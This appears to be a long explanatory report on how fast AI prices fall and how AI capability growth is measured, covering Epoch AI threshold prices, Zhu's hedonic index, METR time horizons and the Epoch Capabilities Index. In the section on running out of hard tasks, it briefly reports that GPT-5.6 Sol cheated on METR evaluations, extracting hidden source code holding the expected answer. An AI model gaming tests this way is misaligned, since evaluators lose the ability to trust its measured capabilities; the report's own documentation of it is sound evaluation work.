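They also tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they attributed a price fall of about 3x a year to better algorithms. On a log scale, that is between half and two thirds of the total fall.

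Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by 3–18x a year. An earlier workshop version of the paper described this cost only as flat or rising.

### The plunging price of thought

The most thorough estimate so far is in *The plunging price of thought*, which Roodman (2026) wrote with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond (science) and chess puzzles (games).

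A reasoning model has no single cost, because the number of tokens it uses on a question can vary. Suppose a strong model scores 80% on a benchmark with no limit on how long it reasons. It is hard to tell from that result how much a score of 60% would cost. Roodman and Emberson therefore simulated token budgets, which limit how many tokens a model can use on a question.

A simplified example shows why token budgets matter. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and attempts 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly using 1,000 tokens each and another 20 correctly using 10,000 tokens each. It gets the last 20 wrong after using 20,000 tokens each. It therefore scores 80% using 660,000 tokens, or 6.6 cents a question. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per question, it would still have answered 60 correctly, for 1 cent a question. A researcher who didn't simulate that budget would overestimate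 the price of a 60% score by a factor of 6.6.

Simulating different budgets gives a curve of score against cost for each model. The cost frontier is the lowest cost of reaching each score with any model available on a given date. Each threshold price is a point on this frontier, and the study measures how fast these prices fall. The simulation is imperfect because a model that knew it had only 1,000 tokens might have worked differently and scored higher.

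The average fall by this method was 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. The table shows how the rate varied between benchmarks. It gives the slowest result for games, the fastest for mathematics, and what each rate would amount to over three years.

| | Fall in a quarter | Annual factor | Total fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, slowest | 39% | 7x | 380x |
| Average | 47% | 13x | 2,000x |
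| Mathematics, fastest | 52% | 19x | 6,700x |

After three years, the price of reaching the mathematics score has fallen about 18 times further than the price of reaching the games score. The 13x average is therefore a poor guide to the price of any particular task.

Prices fell steadily on some tests, but on others they stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish account of the report. An estimate for a single score can change a lot depending on whether the data include one of these drops.

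Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 could reach it for about $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna, released just under 18 months later by their dates, could reach it for $0.0004. They calculate a 725-fold fall in price, which is about 80-fold a year. This case is unusually fast, since the price would have fallen only 45-fold in that time at the average rate. Their release date for o3, 31 January 2025, is also doubtful, because that is when the smaller o3-mini came out, and o3 itself followed in April. If the $0.30 model was the full o3, the price fell over about 15 months, at a rate of nearly 200-fold a year.

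The study's direct measurements start in 2023. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the earlier part of the published curve is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. The evidence for a 13x annual decline is therefore good over three years but much weaker over five.

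CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to estimate that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. This separate estimate covers a single year and a different mix of tests. On a log scale, the decline is about a third faster than 13x, which is a modest disagreement for data this noisy.

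### Prices fall fastest at first

The price of a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, equivalent to 75x a year. Two years later, the price falls 32% a quarter, equivalent to 4.7x a year.

If the log rate declines steadily between those two points, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Forecasters should therefore expect the price of today's best performance to fall much faster than the price of performance that was already available two years ago, and they should adjust the 13x figure in both cases. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because the slowdown is pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

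Models keep reaching new scores, and the price of each new score starts falling at the faster rate, so this pattern does not mean that AI as a whole is getting cheaper more slowly. The pattern may also explain why Cottier and colleagues found the fastest falls in their latest data, since scores that models had only just reached were still in their first year.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the slowdown reflects a scarcity premium. The first company to offer a new level of performance can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

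The shape of the cost curves is another possible explanation. The last few points of a model's score are usually its most expensive. In the robot tests, an extra percentage point cost about 6 cents per attempt with Opus 5.5 but 57 cents with Gemini 4 Argon, which was close to its ceiling. A model that only just reaches a threshold does so at this expensive end of its curve. Its successor may reach the same score with a short answer, even if it is only slightly better, and the threshold price then falls sharply. This is a real technical gain, unlike a shrinking margin, but a given score can benefit from it only once or twice.

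### Price wars and subsidies

A falling price may also mean that companies are selling at a loss. Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume?* quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their newest models by as much as half while the cost of building AI kept rising. Talking Points Memo takes this as a sign of weak demand. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, argues that investors are subsidising AI's users and that the price would fall much more slowly if it included the companies' losses.

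A single price cut of 50% matters little, because at 13x a year prices fall that much every 3.3 months. A large change in margins would matter more. Suppose the cheapest adequate seller charged twice its costs in 2023 and charges half its costs now. That would explain a factor of four in the total price fall of about 2,000-fold over three years. Costs would then have fallen about 500-fold, or 8x a year. In that case, 13x would considerably overstate technical progress, though progress would still be very fast.

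Gundlach and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Multiplying their estimate of 3x a year for algorithms by Zheng and colleagues' estimate of 1.43x a year for chips gives 4.3x a year. This is probably a better baseline than 13x for the cost of producing a fixed level of performance over a long period, since margins can't shrink forever. The price trend, whatever its cause, is more relevant to someone who just wants to know what they will pay next year.

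*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* avoids the problem by reporting token counts alongside cost, because price cuts don't affect token counts. But token counts are also flawed, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

### Models tuned to benchmarks

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train models on similar questions. A cheap model might then match an older one on GPQA Diamond but be worse at most other scientific work. In that case, the price of reaching the threshold score would fall more than the price of equally useful work.

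Roodman and Emberson call this "benchmark-maxxing". According to the Hindustan Times, it cannot explain the whole result, which is plausible given the size of the fall. If tuning made the fall look five times larger than it was for equally useful models, the true fall over three years would be about 400-fold, or 7.4x a year. Also adjusting for the fourfold change in margins from the earlier example would reduce it to 100-fold, which is still 4.7x a year.

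The differences between benchmarks provide a little evidence about tuning. Prices fell more slowly for games than for mathematics, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' mathematics but few to improve their chess. If tuning affects games less, their rate of 7–10x a year may be closer to the general rate. But targeted training can also improve a model's mathematical ability as well as its benchmark scores, so some of the gap may reflect real improvement rather than bias.

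### Scores and correct answers

Many buyers need answers that are entirely right, and a benchmark score may not show how often they get them. Results from November 2026 on questions about analog circuits, which process continuous signals such as sound, show that a given score had become much cheaper but a fully correct answer only somewhat cheaper.

The two prices can diverge when a benchmark gives partial credit. In the invented example below, two models earn the same average score, but the newer one gets more answers partly right and fewer completely right.

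| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Share of attempts fully correct | 50% | 10% |
| Cost per fully correct answer | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Same, with $5 to check each attempt | $12.00 | $50.50 |

The cost per fully correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The newer model needs ten attempts on average and the older one needs two. So although the cost of reaching the score fell by a factor of 20, the cost of a fully correct answer fell only by a factor of four.

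Even that assumes the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. If an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the newer model is about four times as expensive as the older one. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article makes a similar point about office work, where the full cost includes retries, automatic checks and a person's final approval. The reader expects that cost to fall much more slowly than 13x a year. For work like this, once the model costs a few cents, making it cheaper saves almost nothing, and the total cost falls only if the model is right more often or checking its answers gets cheaper.

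## Why does a price index for AI services show a slower fall?

A price index for AI services averages price changes across all the models on sale, while a threshold price follows only the cheapest model that is good enough. The most detailed index so far is in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence*, whose November 2026 version estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That is a log rate of 0.51, a fifth of the 2.56 implied by Epoch AI's 13x a year. Even the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, 5x a year, is a log rate of 1.61.

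Statisticians need an average of this kind to work out how much of the growth in AI spending is growth in real output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently uses matched models to price consumer software, with no hedonic adjustment. Zhu finds that matched-model indices for AI services fell by only 7% a year, a log rate of 0.07.

### Prices and capability scores

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from web pages saved in the Internet Archive. Each price is an average per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. List prices leave out discounts for large customers, so if those discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than the index. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and found no errors, but none of the 40 came from the archived pages, which are the only source of prices for the main estimate.

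To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 782 models. A single benchmark would not work, because none covers every model and the best models get nearly full marks on the older ones. The formula is:

ln[s/(1 − s)] = a(θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark as a fraction, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Setting a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond fixes the scale. The formula predicts that a model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on GPQA Diamond, a model at 1 scores 73%, and a model at 2 scores 88%.

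Ten of the benchmarks, called anchors, link older models to newer ones. Each anchor needs at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and at least ten from later models, and must still distinguish the later models from each other. Zhu estimates the anchors' difficulty first and holds it fixed while placing everything else on the scale, so a flaw in an anchor affects the whole scale.

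### From scores to an index

The index comes from a hedonic regression of log price on capability and month, of the same form as the one for hard drives. Zhu runs it on 13 months of data, keeps the price change between the last two months, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. Chaining these changes gives the index. This method lets the value of capability change over time, and it fell. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first 13 months and about 1.9 times as much in the last 13.

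Each monthly change has two parts:

change in log index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The coefficient β is the increase in log price associated with one extra standard deviation of capability. Over the 18 months, the average listed price rose at a log rate of 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations in total, and multiplying the annual rise by β gives a quality adjustment of 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell at a log rate of 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51 a year. All of the fall comes from better models at similar prices, so its size depends heavily on β.

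The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89 log points, a fall of between 10% and 59% a year. The matched-model figure is 86% smaller than the central estimate because AI developers, like Intel after 2009, rarely cut the list price of an existing product.

Zhu's index may fall too slowly because its regression includes every listing, old or new. Stale prices on old products shrink the measured fall, as they did in the hard-drive example. Old listings belong in an average of everything on sale, but they make the index a poor guide to what new models offer for the money.

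### Falls when new models enter

The index fell in steps, with half of the total decline occurring in February and September 2025. In September the log index fell by 0.23, and Zhu attributes 43% of that to GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounts for 34% of February's fall of 0.15. In the three months with the largest falls, the models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002.

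With so few steps, the choice of months matters. Starting in February 2025 instead of January leaves out DeepSeek-R1's arrival and lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The entire fall happened in 2025, when the log index dropped by 0.81. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Prices may still have been falling, but even a drop of 0.19 in seven months would be a little over a third of the 2025 pace.

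The August version of the paper reported a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026, the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of the archive. Of that month's 242 listings, 233 were new to the data, but among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu dropped August after seeing its effect, overriding a rule fixed in advance. The problem with August is plain and the correction made the headline result less striking, which lessens the suspicion that changing the period after seeing the results would normally raise.

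### Suspect benchmarks

Capability is an estimate, and Zhu tried three ways of handling the error in it. The method Zhu chose in advance repeats the calculation with 20 random draws from the range of plausible values for each model's capability. The randomness in these draws is unrelated to price, so it weakens the measured link between capability and price and makes the fall look smaller. Another method, regression calibration, pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, and the simplest method treats the estimates as exact.

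Zhu also checked the anchors for contamination, which happens when a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training and so scores higher than its ability warrants. One sign of this is that equally capable models score differently depending on the year they came out. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed this pattern. They were GPQA Diamond and five older tests of general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics.

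The table shows the annual log rate of decline under each method, with and without those six anchors.

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

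The central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, which correspond to falls of 29–59% a year. Zhu does not claim to know which method is right. If all ten anchors are sound, 0.75 seems a better estimate than 0.51, because the random draws bias the rate downwards. Without the suspect anchors, the three methods give almost the same rate.

Removing the six anchors barely changes the order of the models (the rank correlation between the two versions of the scale is 0.998), but it roughly halves β under two of the three methods. For example, β falls from 1.00 to 0.48 when Zhu treats the estimates as exact. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and removing the anchors changed those distances.

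The invented example below has three models, which both scales put in the same order.

| | Price | Capability on scale A | Capability on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, year 1 | $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong model, year 1 | $2 | 2 | 2 |
| New model, year 2 | $2 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated year 1 price of the new model's capability | | $4.00 | $2.83 |
| Fall in quality-adjusted price | | 50% | 29% |

On scale A, the strong model is one point better than the weak one and costs twice as much, so each point doubles the price. The new model is one point better than the strong one, so it would have cost $4 in the first year. On scale B, it takes two points to double the price, so one point multiplies it by only 1.41. The new model leads the strong one by one point on both scales, but the fall in log price is half as large on scale B.

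The audit can't show which version of the capability scale is better. Models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions, so the six anchors may not be contaminated. The four remaining anchors are two mathematics tests, a test of machine-learning work, and a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of tasks a model can complete. Removing the six therefore also shifts the scale from general knowledge towards technical skills, which could explain some of the change in the rate.

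### The OECD index

The OECD has its own quality-adjusted price index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the log rate of decline 0.88 a year. The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 for models that read and write text, which is a log rate of about 0.7, or 51% a year. The earlier figure also covers image and audio models, so the difference between the two rates is weak evidence of a slowdown.

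Both figures fall within Zhu's range, but they offer only modest support for it because the two indices use similar methods. The OECD also collects list prices, assumes three input tokens for every output token, and averages several benchmarks to measure quality, according to its methods note, *AIKoD data*.

Unlike Zhu's main index, the OECD's index adjusts prices for reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but don't see. The formula in the note multiplies the output price by the share of output tokens that appear in the final answer. If a model writes three hidden tokens for each visible one, the formula cuts its output price by three quarters, although the customer pays four times as much per visible token. The note probably has the ratio upside down. If the OECD really calculates prices this way, its index overstates the fall, because reasoning models have become more common.

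### Why threshold prices fall faster

Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens, and an eleventh, just as capable, launches at $1. The measured fall in price depends on how much weight the new model gets in the index.

| Measure | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 0% |
| Hedonic index, each model counted equally | 19% |
| Hedonic index weighted by use, if half of all use moves to the new model | 68% |
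| Threshold price | 90% |

Price gaps this large exist in the real market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that open models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence.

Zhu's index counts models equally because data on their use do not cover the whole period. For 2025, Zhu had usage figures for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. A single hedonic regression on these models gives a log rate of 1.94, or 7x a year, when each counts equally. Weighting them by the tokens customers used raises the rate to 3.07, or about 22x a year.

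Epoch AI's 13x falls between those two rates. The subset is small and the intervals are wide (1.05 to 2.80 unweighted and 1.70 to 4.06 weighted), but this is the best available evidence on the gap, and it suggests that much of the gap comes from the many listed models that few people use. Even without weights, prices in this subset fell far faster than the full index, which dropped by only 0.81 in 2025.

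Following the cheapest model seems to explain less of the difference than one might expect. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell at a log rate of 0.46, or 1.6x a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell at 0.84, or 2.3x a year. One reason these rates are low is that 14 models were already above the lower threshold in January 2025 and seven were above the higher one, whereas threshold prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. But Roodman and Emberson found that prices still fall 4.7x a year two years later, so this is only part of the explanation. Errors in the capability scale may be another part, since a single cheap model with an inflated capability estimate can set the lowest price. Across Zhu's random draws, the 0.84 rate ranges from 0.22 to 1.45.

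The studies also cover different periods, but timing is probably a minor factor. Epoch AI's first threshold study barely overlaps with Zhu's, as it ran from April 2023 to March 2025 according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But when Zhu starts the index in February 2024, using a single regression, the rate drops to 0.26. CatalystNeuro's estimate of a 30-fold fall covers the year to August 2026, which includes all seven months in which Zhu's index was flat.

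### Tokens and tasks

Epoch AI's 13x figure measures the cost of answering a question, while Zhu's main index measures the price of a token. If a new model matches an older model's score with a shorter answer, the cost per question falls further than the price per token. This difference can't explain most of the gap either, because Epoch AI's first study also used prices per token and found falls of at least 9x a year.

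The number of tokens used per task can also rise. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use so many more tokens that the effective cost of using AI may be going up. The threshold price can still be falling, since customers can spend more on harder tasks while the old tasks get cheaper.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index give annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The data therefore can't show whether the price per task rose or fell, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the August version.

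The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count.

These series also cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026. A threshold price depends entirely on the models on that frontier. A test would need monthly token counts for the frontier models on the same tasks.

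## How fast are AI capability and algorithmic efficiency rising, and on what scale?

Unlike a price, AI capability has no true zero or fixed unit, so "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning. Suppose one model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and its successor answers 90%. The successor gives 1.125 times as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, and its odds of being right are 2.25 times as high (9:1 rather than 4:1). One could use any of these ratios to measure the improvement, and a harder benchmark would change all three.

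Researchers avoid this problem by measuring something that has a unit, such as working time or computation, or by building an index and comparing only the differences between scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs to do them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

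METR first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software, ranging from short routine jobs to machine-learning problems that take an expert about eight hours. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

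Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Under the same formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, or a 67% chance of success. On a half-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

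A time horizon is measured in minutes, so its growth can be expressed as an annual factor. The first estimate below comes from METR's original 2025 paper. The others come from the January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR (2026) revised the task set.

| | Doubling time | Annual factor | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4x | 1.22 |
| January 2026 update, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 1.93 |
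| January 2026 update, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 2.84 |

A forum essay also titled *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. Growth clearly sped up, but the size of the change depends heavily on the starting year.

These factors describe task length rather than ability. Someone who can finish a one-month project probably needs little extra skill to finish a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might take a significant gain in skill. The horizon could therefore double faster and faster even if ability rose steadily.

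### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By January 2026 it had few such tasks left for the newest models. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. That doubt applies less to the 89-day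 doubling time, which METR calculated before Opus 4.6 came out.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

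In November 2026 METR published results from a broader task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

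### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the first point. A computer can score all its original tasks, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require a model to use a limited resource efficiently.

The bias in the sample affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. For example, if the testers took 10% longer than typical experts on one-hour tasks and twice as long on ten-hour tasks, METR would overstate the growth between those lengths by a factor of 1.8.

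Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models may improve at different rates on tidy and messy work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. This is direct evidence about useful work, but it covers only four months. Staff may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

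A time horizon also doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Suppose last year's best model had a one-hour horizon at $10 per task, and this year's has an eight-hour horizon at $100 per task but only a three-hour horizon at $10. The ordinary horizon has grown 8x, while the horizon at a fixed $10 per task has grown 3x. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on benchmarks has become much more expensive, so some of the growth in METR's horizons probably comes from spending more per task.

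### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests than METR's tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which uses 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. Their formula has the same form as Zhu's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the benchmark's sharpness. METR uses the same formula, with the log horizon in place of capability and the log task length in place of difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas Ho and colleagues have to estimate it from the models' scores.

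The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 46% higher. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the ECI so that the same two models score 130 and 150, a difference of only 15%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where the zero is set.

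Comparisons between gaps still hold when the scale changes. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is 0.56 units above GPT-4, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, or 20 points on the ECI. If that ratio holds across the scale, the best models improved by about 13 ECI points a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to cover the gap between the two models.

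This still doesn't give an annual factor, because the effect of an extra unit depends on the benchmark. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7 (e^0.55) on WinoGrande and by nine on a benchmark with an α of 4.

Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Each extra unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, so at 0.55 units a year the horizon grows 7.6x a year and doubles about every four months. On the ECI scale, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points or so. This growth rate is similar to METR's own trend, but the similarity is not independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues used METR's data to fit the relationship between scores and horizons.

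A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The rate therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning.

### Has progress accelerated?

Ho and colleagues detected a change in the trend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This is weak evidence on its own, since their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

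Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a better test. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each record. It then checks how well each curve predicts the next six months, adds another observation and repeats. The test scores curves only on results they were not fitted to, because a flexible curve can always match past data closely.

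The test used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test can't establish an exact rate.

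Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so part of the acceleration elsewhere may come from letting models use more resources. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated mostly involve programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models by trial and error on large numbers of problems. METR's results on tasks that need judgement give some reason to think progress has not accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

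Anthropic's models may have started improving faster again since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

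### The S-curve alternative

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a single S-curve to the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

Newer models have made that curve hard to defend. A curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about three hours, so the curve should level off at no more than about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the following February, and only the very bottom of the estimate's uncertainty range is below six.

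Their other model has two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning, which multiplies those abilities. The inflection points are in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning began to add to progress just as gains from the base model were running out, so the two together looked like one steady exponential.

Ge and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. In their model, the contributions of several technologies multiply, and each grows exponentially until it levels off at a different time. Total growth continues until the last one levels off, but the log rate drops each time one does. Keeping up the pace therefore requires new breakthroughs, and we can't tell from the data whether those will come.

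Their statistical case is weaker than this argument. They tested how well each curve fitted the data used to draw it, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. They also measured errors in minutes instead of on a log scale, so the result depends almost entirely on the last few models. Predicting four hours for a model with a three-hour horizon counts as a 60-minute error, while predicting one minute for a model with a four-minute horizon counts as only a three-minute error.

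The two-curve model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026. By then, METR's older tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. The ECI shows no sign of a plateau, but a slowdown that began in mid-2026 would barely be visible yet. Ge and colleagues themselves consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### Perplexity as a common scale

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so this scale has a natural starting point, unlike a capability index.

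Perplexities are still difficult to compare across developers, because different developers divide text into tokens differently. The logarithm of perplexity is the average prediction error per token. Suppose two models have the same total error of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their average errors are 2.0 and 2.5, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, even though they predict the passage equally well.

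Perplexity also misses gains from the training that follows a model's initial training on text, so it can leave out most of what users care about even if its unit is good. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Other measures show a huge improvement over that period, much of it from reasoning.

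### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit because researchers can count the calculations it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated its growth from their capability scores with the formula:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is training computation, k is how much capability C rises with it, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. Their central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a saving of about 5.9x a year.

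This result is very sensitive to k. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. Two imply 4x and 5x a year, while the third, in which extra computation helped less, implies 20x. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x.

An Epoch AI newsletter essay compares this with other estimates, including two studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the rate at 3x and a 2025 analysis by Scher that puts it much higher.

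| | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3x | 2–40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 1–50x |
| Scher (2025), median result | 16x | |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20x | 2–200x |
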